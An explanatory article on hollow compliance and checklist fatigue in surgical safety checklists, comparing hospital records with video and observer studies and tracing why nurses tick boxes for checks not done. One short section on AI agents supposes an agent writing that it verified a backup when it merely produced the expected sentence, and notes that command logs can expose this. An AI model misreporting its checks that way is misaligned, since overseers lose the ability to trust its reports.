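# Hollow compliance and checklist fatigue in hospital safety protocols

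## What a surgical checklist asks for and what counts as doing it

A surgical safety checklist is a short list of checks that an operating team works through aloud at fixed points in an operation. Hospitals use it to catch slips such as a wrong patient on the table, a forgotten antibiotic or a sponge left in a wound. Hospital records usually show nearly every check as done, but observers in the room or reviewing video often see teams skip items, rush them or tick them in advance. Hollow compliance means that a required check is recorded as done, but the checking it stands for did not happen or could not have caught an error. One suspected cause is checklist fatigue, a decline in attention caused by the number, length or repetition of checks.

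### The WHO checklist

The standard example is the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, or WHO checklist. According to WHO's *Guidelines for Safe Surgery*, groundwork for the guidelines behind it began in autumn 2006, and nearly 100 experts contributed to them. The checklist was launched on 25 June 2008 with a press release that put the number of major operations worldwide at 234 million a year (reprinted in Harvard School of Public Health's *WHO and HSPH Collaborate for Safe Surgery Checklists to Prevent Deaths*, 2008).

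The surgical checklist was based on an old idea. Boeing wrote checklists for its pilots after a 1935 crash in which the crew took off without releasing a lock on the aircraft's controls (Kwong, Cole and colleagues, 2025, *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations*). Between 2003 and 2005, intensive care units in Michigan used a checklist to cut bloodstream infections. The surgical version spread fast, and *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* reports that more than 4,130 hospitals in 122 countries require it.

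After the launch, WHO (2009) published an implementation manual. It cites lower death and complication rates in hospitals that tried the checklist, then goes through the 19 items one by one. The items are spread over three pauses.

| Pause | When | Who must be there | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Before anaesthesia | Nurse and anaesthetist | Identity, site, procedure and consent; mark on the site; anaesthesia machine and drugs; pulse oximeter (a sensor for oxygen in the blood); allergies; difficult airway or risk of inhaling stomach contents; risk of losing more than 500 ml of blood |
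| Time-out | Before the first incision | Nurse, anaesthetist and surgeon | Introductions by name and role; patient, procedure and place of incision; antibiotics within the last 60 minutes; surgeon's critical steps, duration and expected blood loss; anaesthetist's concerns; nurses' report on sterility and equipment; essential scans on display |
| Sign-out | Before the patient leaves the room | Nurse, anaesthetist and surgeon | Name of the procedure performed; counts of instruments, sponges and needles; specimen labels; equipment problems; concerns for recovery |

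Some of these are procedural checks, whose answers someone can look up or see, such as the name on the wristband or the time of the antibiotic dose. Others are communication prompts, which get one person to tell the rest of the team something they may not know, such as who the speaker is or what problems the speaker expects. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, sorted a Copenhagen hospital's checklist this way. The line between the two types is not always clear, since they classed the check of the anaesthesia machine as a communication prompt, though it is at least as much an equipment test.

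The checklist can prevent harm in two ways. First, it reminds the team of steps they might miss. A team on its fifth hernia repair of the day may not notice that nobody gave the antibiotic, but a nurse who has to ask about it will, while there is still time to give it. Second, it gets people talking. *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* describes the checklist as a way to start a dialogue and flatten the surgical team's hierarchy, in the hope that team members will share what they know.

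One attentive reader would be enough for the memory part, but the dialogue needs a speaker and listeners. WHO therefore wants every step confirmed aloud and expects the list to be "far less effective if used solely as a written instrument". A guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality for hospitals that rewrite the list, *Does Our Checklist Meet the Goals of the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist?*, also includes the question of whether staff will read every item aloud from the list, not from memory, so that everyone can hear.

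WHO also wanted the checklist to be quick, with each pause covering five to nine items and taking no more than a minute. In a routine case, the surgeon may simply say that it is routine and how long it will take, and the anaesthetist may say that he or she has no special concern. This brevity is sensible, but it makes the check hard to judge from outside, because "no special concern" sounds the same whether or not the anaesthetist has just thought about the patient.

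### Who runs it, who ticks it and who gets the figures

WHO puts one person, the checklist coordinator, in charge of the checklist. This will often be the circulating nurse, who moves about the room outside the sterile area, but any clinician in the operation can take the role. The coordinator puts each question to the right person and can hold up the operation until the answer is satisfactory, which WHO concedes may "alienate or irritate" colleagues. Hospitals can put the paper form in the patient's record or keep it for quality review "if desired", but WHO doesn't require either.

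Hospitals have since given the form a larger role. In the Copenhagen department, the list exists only as a screen in the electronic record, and only the operating room nurses may tick it. A surgeon did the talking at the time-out in 43 of the 45 operations that Møller and colleagues assessed on video, so the nurse who ticks the list is often confirming what someone else did.

The Ottawa Hospital's *Surgical Safety Checklist* explains that every Ontario hospital that performs surgery must report its use of the checklist to the provincial government and the public. Ontario Health's *Surgical Safety Checklist Completion* defines a checklist as complete when the coordinator confirms that the team has "implemented and or addressed" all the items in all three phases. "Addressed" is loose enough that a team could address an item by mentioning it. Hospitals supply the numbers themselves. The provincial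 figure for January to June 2025 was 99.5%, with percentages for only 18 hospital sites, and Ontario Health advises caution because so few hospitals sent in data.

Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, studied how one large Canadian teaching hospital reported checklist compliance, and observed 51 operations there. They found that the hospital's reports came from a separate compliance form in the electronic record, not from the checklist itself. At the time, nobody audited what the hospital sent to the ministry.

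### Five meanings of "complete"

Commenting on a study of checklists, Lucian Leape, a Harvard professor of public health, said that complications fall because teams perform the actions on the list, not because someone ticks it off (*Proper Training Necessary for Effective Surgical Safety Checklist Use*, Becker's Hospital Review). But studies often do not make clear what the teams did. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a systematic review of 300 studies, found that only 38% gave any description of how teams completed the list.

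At least five different facts can stand behind the word "complete":

- **Ticked:** someone ticked the box.
- **Started:** the team held the pause.
- **Spoken:** someone said the item aloud during its pause.
- **Heard:** the people who had to be there stopped what they were doing and listened.
- **Looked at:** someone compared the item with the evidence, meaning the wristband, the chart, the scan, the machine or the patient.

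Møller and colleagues score several of these separately. Their "compliance" score measures whether the team held each pause at the right time. Their "quality" score is the share of items done. On video, an item counts as done if someone said it aloud at the right time (observed completion), and in the record it counts if it was ticked (documented completion). "Engagement" is the share of people present who had stopped other work and were paying attention. None of the scores covers whether anyone looked at the evidence, and a camera with a view of the whole room probably could not show that for every item.

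In an invented example, a surgical team is removing a patient's right kidney, which has a tumour. The hospital uses the 19 WHO items and has added one of its own to the time-out, a check that the patient is wearing stockings to prevent blood clots. The checklist therefore has 20 items, with seven at sign-in, eight at time-out and five at sign-out.

At sign-in, the nurse checks the wristband and consent form with the patient, then asks about allergies and compares the answer with the chart while the anaesthetist listens. She then turns away to open instruments, and the anaesthetist asks the patient about heartburn and loose teeth and looks into the patient's mouth. He has already tested the anaesthesia machine and put the oximeter on the patient's finger without telling anyone. Nobody checks the surgical site mark or mentions possible blood loss.

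At the time-out, the team skips the introductions but says the other seven items aloud. Everyone stops while the nurse reads the patient's name and procedure off the consent form, someone confirms that the antibiotic has been given, and the surgeon warns that the scan shows the tumour close to a large vein. The surgeon then starts arranging the drapes, and half the room is busy during the last four items. Two of those answers are based on something that somebody has seen: the strip that shows whether the instruments are sterile and the scan on the wall. The anaesthetist says "no concerns" and the nurse says "stockings, yes" purely out of habit.

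All 20 boxes on the checklist are ticked, but there is no sign-out, because the surgeon leaves while an assistant closes the wound. The nurses have counted the sponges, needles and instruments between themselves, and one of them has compared the specimen label with the wristband.

| Meaning of "complete" | Result |
|---|---|
| Ticked | 20 of 20 items (100%) |
| Started | 2 of 3 pauses, which hold 15 of the 20 items (75%) |
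| Spoken | 10 of 20 items (50%) |
| Heard | 5 of 20 items (25%) |
| Looked at | 11 of 20 items (55%) |

A hospital that counted only ticks would record this operation as a success, while an observer who scored speech would give it 50%. A stricter standard does not always produce a lower count. Staff looked at more items than they spoke about, because they checked the machine, the oximeter, the counts and the specimen label without announcing it at a pause. A low score for speech can therefore exaggerate how much checking was missed. A speech score can also overstate the checking, since three of the ten spoken answers were not based on any check. Only four items (identity, allergies, the name and procedure at the time-out, and the surgeon's plan) were complete in all five senses.

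### Which cases are hollow

The phrase "could not have caught an error" is the hard part of the definition of hollow compliance to apply. A rough test is to suppose that the item being checked had been wrong that day, and ask whether people would have done anything differently.

Six items in the kidney operation clearly fail because nobody did them: the mark on the skin, the risk of blood loss, the introductions, and the sign-out items on the procedure's name, equipment problems and recovery. The three items answered out of habit are harder to judge, because the same check can catch one error and miss another. Asking about the antibiotic may well remind an anaesthetist who forgot to give it, but it would not catch a dose given two hours earlier, because the answer would still have been "yes, given".

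A procedural check is not hollow just because it is done silently. Møller and colleagues report that staff in Copenhagen had checked the anaesthesia machine and the oximeter, but in 44 of 45 operations nobody said so, and the observers scored both items as not completed. The silent check would presumably still have revealed a faulty machine, but colleagues lost the chance to object, and the nurse who ticked the box may have been guessing. A communication prompt requires speech, so a surgeon who thinks hard about blood loss but tells nobody has not completed it.

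Skipping an item on purpose, because it is irrelevant or because an emergency requires it, is not hollow if the record shows it. The WHO form has a "not applicable" box for the site mark, the antibiotic and the scans. For the antibiotic, WHO wants the team to agree aloud before anyone ticks the box. In an emergency, the team may go ahead without an oximeter if they agree that they must. Recording "yes" for a site mark that nobody needed is harmless, but it is hollow because a later reader cannot tell it from a mark that somebody saw.

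**Pre-charting** is ticking a box before doing the check. One nurse showed Facey and colleagues a screen with every box ticked while the team was still putting the patient to sleep. If the team then does the checks properly, the patient loses nothing and the compliance is not hollow. But the tick is worthless as evidence, because it would look the same if the team had forgotten. Doing the check itself too early is a different problem. The Copenhagen nurses counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before the final closure of the wound, and a count at that point cannot catch a sponge lost afterwards.

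Observers will usually count an item as completed if someone reads it aloud, even when nobody is listening. An identity check is still real if the nurse looks at the wristband as she reads, because she could catch a wrong patient, but it is hollow if she only recites the line from the screen. A communication prompt is hollow without listeners, however well she reads it. CPOC's *NatSSIPs*, a British summary for theatre staff, asks for a team that is "present in mind & body" at the time-out.

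**An honest "not done"** is never hollow. The patient may be in more danger than in any of the cases above, but the record is accurate and somebody can act on it. This answer seems to be rare where the form discourages it. At the hospital that Facey and colleagues studied, nurses could answer "no", but most did not see that as a viable option.

Falsifying a record means knowingly entering something untrue, which is professional misconduct for nurses in Ontario. Hollow compliance can overlap with falsification, but it doesn't require that knowledge. A nurse who asks about the stockings, hears "yes" and ticks the box has accurately recorded what she heard, but the check was still empty. Someone can also falsify the record of a good check, for instance by changing its time to fit a rule. Pre-charting falls between the two. Facey and colleagues describe it as a technical violation of the nurses'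 documentation standards and as a practice the reporting system pushed nurses into.

Sensible adaptation differs from hollow compliance because it is done openly. WHO encourages hospitals to change the list but strongly warns them against dropping a step because they cannot manage it under present conditions. *National Safety Standards for Invasive Procedures 2* (2023), from Britain's Centre for Perioperative Care (CPOC), a partnership of professional bodies, goes further. It separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, and lets clinicians depart from a "should" if they can justify the decision with a risk assessment. It also replaces the 500 ml threshold for blood loss with a discussion of the particular patient. Teams can merge the sign-in with the time-out for minor procedures. Where the opening is too small to lose a swab in, they can skip the full count but must still account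 for every guidewire. A team that follows these rules can do fewer checks than the WHO list contains and still keep an accurate record.

The closest idea in the research literature comes from outside hospitals. *More to safety compliance than meets the eye* (Hu, Yeo and Griffin, 2020) distinguishes deep compliance from surface compliance. *Exploring the relationships among safety leadership, safety climate, psychological contract of safety* (Omidi, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) explains that workers in deep compliance put effort into keeping the workplace safe, while those in surface compliance put effort into showing that they have complied.

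That distinction is about a person's state of mind, whereas hollow compliance depends on whether the record matches what happened, so even a conscientious nurse can produce a hollow tick. The evidence on surface compliance is also mixed. Hu and colleagues found that it was associated with more accidents, injuries and near misses, while Omidi and colleagues, who surveyed 205 Iranian steelworkers, found an association with slightly fewer. The Iranian result may be partly due to the questionnaire, because one of its statements for surface compliance was "I use the correct safety procedures for carrying out my job", which sounds like plain compliance.

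### The same question for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, sending messages or running commands. Some of those actions are as hard to undo as an incision, so an obvious precaution is to require pre-action reasoning, in which the agent writes out what it will do, what could go wrong and what it has verified before it acts. Facey and colleagues think their findings apply to other workers who have to show in writing that they followed a safety protocol. They had people in mind, but an agent that must write "I have confirmed that a backup exists" before it deletes a database is in much the same position as the nurse at the screen. The agent may write that sentence because it checked the backup or because such a sentence is expected there, and the wording can be identical. The meanings of "complete" carry over with small changes. It can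 mean that the text exists, that the agent wrote it before acting, that it deals with the risk at hand, that a person or program with the power to stop the action reads it, or that the agent examined the backup. The agent is easier to check than a surgical team in one respect, since a reviewer can use a log of its commands to see whether it ever opened the backup, while the equivalent check in an operating room takes an observer or a camera.

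## How far hospital records and observed practice diverge

The kidney operation above is fictional, but researchers who compare a hospital's records with recordings of the same operations find scores close to its 100% for items ticked and 50% for items spoken. The size of the gap depends a good deal on what they count, though, and published figures for observed practice range from 3.5% to almost 100%.

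### Forty-five operations in Copenhagen

The most detailed comparison comes from Møller and colleagues in Copenhagen. One operating room in their department had an OR Black Box, which records video and sound from the whole room, the patient's vital signs and data from the surgical equipment. It recorded 47 consecutive gynaecological operations between August and October 2021. The researchers excluded two, one because the sound failed and one because the patient withdrew consent, and scored the other 45. All but one were planned.

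The local checklist has 28 items, with 15 at sign-in, eight at time-out and five at sign-out. Someone had to say an item aloud at the right time for it to count, but the scoring was lenient in most other ways. Nobody else had to respond, and a question about loose teeth was enough for the item on airway problems. Sign-in items counted at any point between the patient's arrival and the start of anaesthesia, even if staff scattered them among other tasks.

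By that standard, the teams completed 47% of the items, while 89% were ticked in the electronic record. Completion on video ranged from 28% to 72% across operations. The median operation was recorded as 98% complete.

| Pause | Teams that held it (video) | Items done (video) | Items ticked (record) | Staff paying attention | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (15 items) | 100% | 40% | 80% | 86% | 1.8 minutes |
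| Time-out (8 items) | 100% | 47% | 95% | 77% | 0.7 minutes |
| Sign-out (5 items) | 80% | 57% | 92% | 66% | 0.7 minutes |

The video score in the sign-out row overstates how well the teams did because it leaves out the nine operations that had no sign-out, whereas the score from the record covers all 45. Counting those nine as zero lowers the video score to about 45%. The overall averages also appear to give the three pauses equal weight, although the sign-in has three times as many items as the sign-out. Adding up the published counts for each item instead gives 541 of a possible 1,260 on video (43%) and 1,086 in the record (86%), so the gap hardly changes.

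The record contains 42 sign-outs, but the video shows only 36. So in at least six operations, a nurse recorded a sign-out that the team either never held or held at a time when it would not have counted.

The median time-out lasted 0.7 minutes (42 seconds), within WHO's one-minute limit, and the shortest took 12 seconds. But the typical team covered only about four of the eight items, spending roughly ten seconds on each, enough to read out a name and hear an answer. Covering all eight in 42 seconds would leave about five seconds each, which seems too short for anything that needs thought.

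People came and went so often during the sign-in that the researchers measured attention only when someone confirmed the patient's identity. People are probably most likely to look up at that moment, so the 86% attention score may be too high. Teams in which more people paused for the checklist did not clearly cover more of its items, except at the sign-out.

In 31 operations, the nurse had ticked nearly every sign-in box. In the other 14, the same several items were blank every time, including the antibiotic, the expected blood loss, the scans and the check of the anaesthesia machine. Nurses seem to have ticked or skipped whole blocks of items, since ticking each box as they heard the item would presumably have left more scattered gaps.

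The records also missed some checks that were done. Somebody confirmed the patient's identity aloud at all 45 sign-ins, but only 39 records have the tick. For team introductions, the record and the video agreed in only five operations. The records overstated compliance on average, and for many items they also did not reliably show which teams had done the check.

### The same comparison in other hospitals

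Another video study produced almost the same time-out figures. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) examined 212 procedures at a single centre between May 2021 and December 2022. They took place in a hybrid operating room, which has built-in imaging equipment so that surgeons can work inside blood vessels. Teams reported doing 95.5% of the time-out items, but the video showed 46.8%. The median was 15 items reported and seven observed. The patient's name was the only item for which the video clearly supported the teams' reports.

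Nobody started a time-out in about one in eight procedures. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start one and less likely to complete it thoroughly, which is a problem because juniors copy them. The researchers also rated how well teams used the checklist, and engagement scored lower than adherence, communication or attitude.

The two single-centre studies used the same type of recorder, so they could share a bias. Giles, Munn and colleagues (2017), in *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres*, used trained human observers in 11 hospitals and also audited medical records. They found an even wider gap: on average, observers saw 27% of checklist components completed, while 86% were marked complete in the records. Only one of the 11 hospitals used the original WHO list, so the low figure reflects many local versions rather than one badly designed form.

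Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) report in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* that an audit of patient notes at their Adelaide hospital put checklist compliance at 100%. Observers in the operating rooms found 3.5% compliance before an improvement project began.

Audio recordings showed a smaller gap. Salgado, Barber and Danic (2019), in *Objective Assessment of Checklist Fidelity Using Digital Audio Recording*, found that teams carried out the checklist accurately 73.6% of the time, compared with a previously reported 97.6%. The earlier rate may well describe different operations, so the comparison is less direct than the Copenhagen one.

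| Study | Setting | Method | Record or report | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Møller and colleagues | One room, 45 operations | Video | 89% | 47% |
| Rennie and colleagues | One centre, 212 procedures, time-out only | Video | 95.5% | 46.8% |
| Giles and colleagues | 11 hospitals | Observers in the room | 86% | 27% |
| Brown and colleagues | One hospital, baseline audit | Observers in the room | 100% | 3.5% |
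| Salgado and colleagues | One hospital | Sound recording | 97.6% (earlier figure) | 73.6% |

For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in Ontario and concluded that staff often documented the checklist as complete when it was not. Asking staff to score themselves doesn't fully solve the problem. *Improving the quality of administration of the Surgical Safety Checklist* (2018) found that operating room staff in New Zealand could tell good checklist use from bad, but scored themselves more leniently than outside observers did.

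Near-perfect records are common but not universal. *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026) describes a Sudanese hospital where the notes recorded team introductions for only 22 of 101 operations. From a figure that low, the hospital can at least see that it has a problem, but not necessarily how big the problem is, because staff also do checks that they forget to tick.

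### Watching without the record

Larger studies tend to report only observed practice, without hospital records to compare it with. They still indicate that Copenhagen's teams were probably not unusually careless.

Pickering and colleagues (2013) observed 294 operations in five British hospitals for *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*. Teams attempted a time-out in 87.4% of operations and a sign-out in only 8.8%. When a time-out took place, the team communicated all the required information in 54.9% of cases, and the whole team was present in 77.4%. Administrative audits had put checklist use at 95%. That is fairly close to the observed rate of time-outs, but it greatly overstates use of the whole checklist, since teams rarely attempted the sign-out.

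Results varied widely among the five hospitals. Teams attempted a time-out in 42% of operations at one hospital and in every operation at another. The share of time-outs that included all the information ranged from 15% to 83%. Surgical specialty had no detectable effect on whether teams attempted the pauses, so the researchers suspected that the differences came from each hospital's culture.

*Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2024) has by far the largest sample, with OR Black Box data on 7,243 procedures at seven North American academic centres. Teams held a time-out in 98.4% of procedures and a debrief, which is roughly equivalent to the sign-out, in 62.3%. About three-quarters of staff paused and took part in the time-out, and just over half did so in the debrief.

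Attendance at the time-outs was much higher than completion of the prompts. Teams that introduced themselves completed 31.3% of the time-out prompts, while teams that did not completed 18.7%. Since 42.6% of teams made introductions, the average was about 24%. Teams that make introductions are probably more diligent with the rest of the checklist too, so the difference doesn't show that introductions cause better time-outs.

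Pairs of observers followed 136 operations at University Hospital Graz in Austria on 36 days in 2015 and 2016. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) rates each day rather than each checklist item, so its results show little about how a check goes wrong. A day earned "very good compliance" if teams used the checklist as intended more than 75% of the time. In 2015, the time-out earned that rating on a third of the days and the sign-out on about a fifth. Both did better in 2016, but with so few days the improvement could be chance.

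The list of errors reveals more than the ratings. The observers noted 22 time-outs that teams held before everyone was in the room. Twice, someone ticked boxes although nobody had answered the question, and twice the coordinator answered their own question. Once, a nurse ticked the time-out items during the sign-in. In the most worrying case, somebody mentioned a mismatch in the operation site and the team continued the time-out regardless. A tick beside "site" would still have been literally true, because the team had discussed the site.

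The Graz observers also saw the opposite error, in eight sign-ins that staff performed but did not document. An earlier paper audit at the same hospital had found the checklist in use in 93.1% of operations but put its completion at only 57.2%. The hospital's quality managers had already suspected that staff sometimes performed checks without ticking them off.

Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, observed 72 time-outs and 32 sign-outs at University Hospital Basel. Surgical teams confirmed nearly every item on a 21-point time-out list at least 96% of the time, including introductions and expected blood loss, which other hospitals mostly skip. A nearly complete time-out is therefore possible in an ordinary working hospital. But only seven of the sign-outs were done properly. In most of the others, the surgeon or the nurses had already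 left or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere.

### Which items survive

Surgical teams almost everywhere confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation. Giles and colleagues saw teams confirm identity in 99% of cases and the operation in 97%, in hospitals where the average checklist component was completed in 27%. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, found a similar pattern in 854 observations at ten hospitals. The table compares their figures with those from Copenhagen.

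| Item | Ticked, Copenhagen | Said aloud, Copenhagen | Observed, Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and procedure at time-out | 100% | 100% | 95–99% |
| Site of the operation at time-out | 100% | 76% | 91% |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 89% | 22% | 39% |
| Essential scans on display | 69% | 2% | 36% |
| Introductions | 96% | 7% | 30% |
| Expected blood loss | 69% | 4% | 19% |

The items fall in roughly the same order in both columns of observations, but they vary much less in the column of ticks. A manager who read only the Copenhagen record would think introductions were going very well, when almost nobody gave their name. The manager might instead look for problems at the sign-in, where the surgical site mark had the fewest ticks (64%).

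The idea that teams do the procedural checks and drop the communication prompts fits Colorado fairly well, but not Copenhagen. In Colorado, teams discussed the expected length of the operation in only 16% of cases, and the figures for blood loss and introductions were also low. In Copenhagen, teams completed 44% of procedural checks and 41% of communication prompts, based on the published counts and the researchers' own classification. Staff there never mentioned the patient's position or the sterile field at the time-out, though both are procedural checks. The surgeon described the critical steps in 69% of operations, and at 34 of the 36 sign-outs somebody named the procedure that the team had just performed.

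Teams may be consistent about saying the things whose omission could lead them to operate on the wrong patient or organ, and less consistent about the rest. Biffl and colleagues think that confirming patient, procedure and site has become part of the culture. They also point out that some of the omitted discussion would have been of little use, because a team that works together every day knows each other's names, and there may not be much to say about blood loss in a hernia repair. These are fair reasons for skipping a particular item, but weaker reasons for ticking it as done.

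In *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist*, Poon, Zuckerman and colleagues (2013) collected observations of 193 time-outs at an American academic hospital. Surgical teams confirmed the patient's identity in fewer than 80% of them, and the procedure was the only item they confirmed in more than 95%.

The sign-out is the weakest of the three pauses in most places, but how often teams hold it varies widely. They did so in 80% of the Copenhagen operations, 62.3% of those at the seven North American centres and 8.8% of the British ones. Teams that do hold it still skip important items. In the sound recordings studied by Salgado and colleagues, only 43% of teams completed the question about instrument, sponge and needle counts, and 22% asked about equipment problems, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Way to Verify Checklist Compliance* (2017).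 The room was quiet during the sign-out about one time in five.

### Why the figures differ so much

Suppose a checklist has 20 items and a team has an 85% chance of doing each one, independently of the others. The team's average score is 85%, but its chance of doing all 20 items is 0.85^20, or about 4%. An auditor who accepts only perfect checklists would therefore report about 4% compliance for the same team. For half of the checklists to be perfect, the team would need to do each item about 96.6% of the time.

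Real omissions aren't independent, so average completion can't be converted into the share of checklists fully completed, or the other way round, without knowing how the omissions cluster. If 15% of teams ignored the list and the rest did all of it, average completion would be 85%, and 85% of checklists would be complete. If every team skipped the same 15% of items, average completion would also be 85%, but no checklist would be complete.

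Copenhagen is close to the last of these cases. In the 45 operations observed there, nobody mentioned the surgical site mark at sign-in, or the patient's position or the sterile field at time-out, so no team completed the whole checklist. Compliance was 100% if measured by whether the team held a time-out, 47% as an average across items, and 0% if every item had to be completed. The hospital could honestly report any of these figures as its compliance rate. Yet in the records, every box was ticked for at least a quarter of the operations.

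This makes the Adelaide figure easier to understand. The 3.5% is much more plausibly the share of checklists that met the whole standard than an average over items. An average that low is hard to believe, because a team that confirmed only the patient and the procedure would already score 10% on a 20-item list. If so, teams could have done most of the items most of the time. The result is still damning next to a record of 100%, which presumably meant that every one of those checklists was in order.

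All-or-nothing scoring does not always give low figures. The British score, 54.9% of time-outs with all the information, is higher than many of the averages. Scores also depend on the number of items in the rule and on what the observer accepts as an item.

In Geneva in 2010, Cullati, Le Du and colleagues followed about 80 time-outs and as many sign-outs for *Is the Surgical Safety Checklist successfully conducted?* (2013). They called an item "confirmed" if one member of the team stated it and "validated" if at least one other member responded. Teams held 99% of the pauses. At the time-out, they confirmed each item between 72% and 100% of the time, which would have looked good in most of the studies above. But a second person validated every item in only 13% of time-outs and 3% of sign-outs.

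The Copenhagen rule required one person to speak, while the Geneva rule required two. The Geneva rule better fits the purpose of reading the checklist aloud, which is to let someone else notice if the first speaker is wrong. A check that gets no response has not reached the team, though a response does not prove that anyone was thinking.

Pooling the studies doesn't solve these problems. *Beyond compliance* (2025), a review of 13 studies, put worldwide compliance at 73% and completeness at 51%. But the studies defined compliance differently, and one relied on surveys or interviews in which everybody claimed to comply. The review estimated that 99.7% of the variation between studies was not due to chance. The 73% is an average of results that measured different things, so it is a poor guide to compliance at any particular hospital.

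### How far to trust the observers

The video studies score silent checks as not done, so they may understate how often teams made the checks. The Copenhagen data allow a rough test of this. Crediting the teams for unspoken checks of the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, and for counts done too early, raises the total from 541 to 659 of 1,260, or from 43% to 52%. Under the more generous assumption that every team also silently checked the patient's position and the sterile field, the figure is 59%, still well below the 86% in the record.

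The real amount of checking could be higher still, because somebody may have looked at the site mark or the scans without saying so. Biffl and colleagues mention that anaesthetists often see patients in a holding area just before the operation, which could explain part of the poor results before anaesthesia in Colorado. Neither explanation applies to the introductions or to a concern that the anaesthetist kept to himself. The speech rule also overstates checking by crediting items that nobody listened to.

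People usually behave better when they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect). If that happened here, ordinary practice is worse than the studies found, and the gap between records and practice is larger. The Colorado researchers tried to avoid the effect by having the hospitals' own operating room staff record what they saw without telling the team. In Copenhagen, the recorder had been running for nearly a year, so people may have stopped noticing it, but staff and patients still had to consent, and the system was turned off if they didn't.

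Observers seem most likely to have influenced the results in the Basel study. Two outsiders stood in the room with a form, and in 21% of the observations somebody on the team openly acknowledged them. Their presence alone doesn't easily explain the 96–100% scores, because they also watched the sign-outs that failed. Being watched may help a team that is already gathered round the patient, but it can't do much once the surgeon has left.

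Observers also disagree about what they see. In the American study by Poon and colleagues, medical students watched 48 time-outs and nurses watched 145, and their results differed significantly on ten of the 11 items. The two groups watched different time-outs, so some of the disagreement could reflect real differences between operations, but chance differences in which operations each group saw are unlikely to explain ten of 11. Video helps because two people can replay the same moment. In Copenhagen, the researchers settled disagreements by discussion, and one of them scored the last ten operations alone.

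The hardest objection to answer is that the hospitals studied may not be typical. The Copenhagen study covered one room in one department, during the day, with almost no emergencies. The hybrid-room and Adelaide studies were also each done at a single centre. The studies of five, seven, ten and 11 hospitals make it unlikely that the omissions are just a local problem, but they also show such large differences between hospitals that nobody could guess a given hospital's figure from the average. Of these, only the Australian study also audited medical records, so there is less evidence on the size of the gap between records and practice than on skipped items.

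The video evidence is also less independent than it looks. The Copenhagen, hybrid-room and seven-centre studies all used the OR Black Box, and the Copenhagen and seven-centre studies share a co-author. The Copenhagen researchers did their scoring at Surgical Safety Technologies, which makes the recorder and has an interest in showing that records can't be trusted. These ties are a reason for caution about the exact numbers, though human observers in Australia, who were not selling a recorder, found a wider gap.

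Finally, a hospital may be less likely to publish when it finds that its records are accurate than when it finds 3.5% compliance behind a record of 100%. Nobody knows how many hospitals have found their records accurate and not published the result.

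## Why staff record checks that did not happen

Skipping a check and recording it as done are separate acts and can have separate causes. A surgeon who leaves before the sign-out may be in a hurry or may think it is pointless, but neither reason explains why a nurse then ticks the box instead of leaving it blank.

One explanation is defensive documentation, which means keeping records chiefly to protect oneself or the institution from blame, an audit or a lawsuit. Records kept for care, by contrast, inform whoever treats the patient next, such as a night doctor who needs to know about an allergy. Many entries serve both purposes. For example, "Surgeon informed at 14.10" helps the next nurse and protects the nurse who wrote it. A rough test for defensive documentation is whether she would still have written the entry if nobody could blame her or audit the chart.

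Unlike a fraudulent entry, a defensive one can be true. *Concerns about putting patients at risk and falsification of records*, from the UK's nursing regulator, the NMC, gives an example of fraud in which a nurse logs hourly checks on a patient while playing on the office computer. The patient comes to no harm, but the case still calls for immediate referral.

Nurses and doctors often hear during training that if it isn't written down, it wasn't done. This is sound advice for people who have done the work, since a court may have little other evidence. But it also makes a blank box look like proof that a check was skipped, so staff who skipped one, or can't remember whether they did it, are safer ticking the box, which will be taken as proof that the check was done.

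There is less direct evidence that fear of lawsuits leads staff to record checks they did not do. Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013), in *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, drew on 112 hours of observation and 39 interviews at two British university hospitals and one in Africa. They suggest that where accountability is weak, a checklist can make staff feel legally and personally exposed, which encourages misleading records. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, found that fear of blame still makes the culture in mental health settings more defensive, although staff want to learn from mistakes. Both findings are at least as much about blame in general as about lawsuits.

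### How nurses came to tick the boxes in advance

The fullest account of false ticks comes from Facey and colleagues, who studied a Canadian teaching hospital between 2017 and 2019. They used institutional ethnography, which traces a puzzle in people's daily work back to the forms, software and policies around them. Three ethnographers and a medical student who had been a pilot spent 185 hours watching the 51 operations. The researchers also questioned 12 nurses on the spot, interviewed eight people who had helped design or introduce the checklist, and used written comments from two staff surveys with 98 and 133 respondents. The clinicians on the research team were not surprised when the pre-charting was discovered.

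The hospital had to report one number to the province, the percentage of operations in which the team performed the checklist, and that number affected its funding. Since the number came from the separate compliance form, an operation counted if staff completed the form, whether or not the team had performed the checklist.

The hospital's target for accurate chart completion was 100%. The "yes" fields on the form were highlighted in red. Staff could technically enter "no", but one nurse wrote in the survey that the chart could not be completed without a "yes", even if some of the team had not taken part.

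A blank box triggered an error alert. The nurse then had to correct the record or give a written reason, and a manager might ask about it. The alert went to whoever had finished the charting, who may not have been in the room for the check, and it could take three weeks to arrive. One nurse explained that by then she would not remember what had happened, and the surgeon, if asked, would only say "of course we did", so she would always answer "yes".

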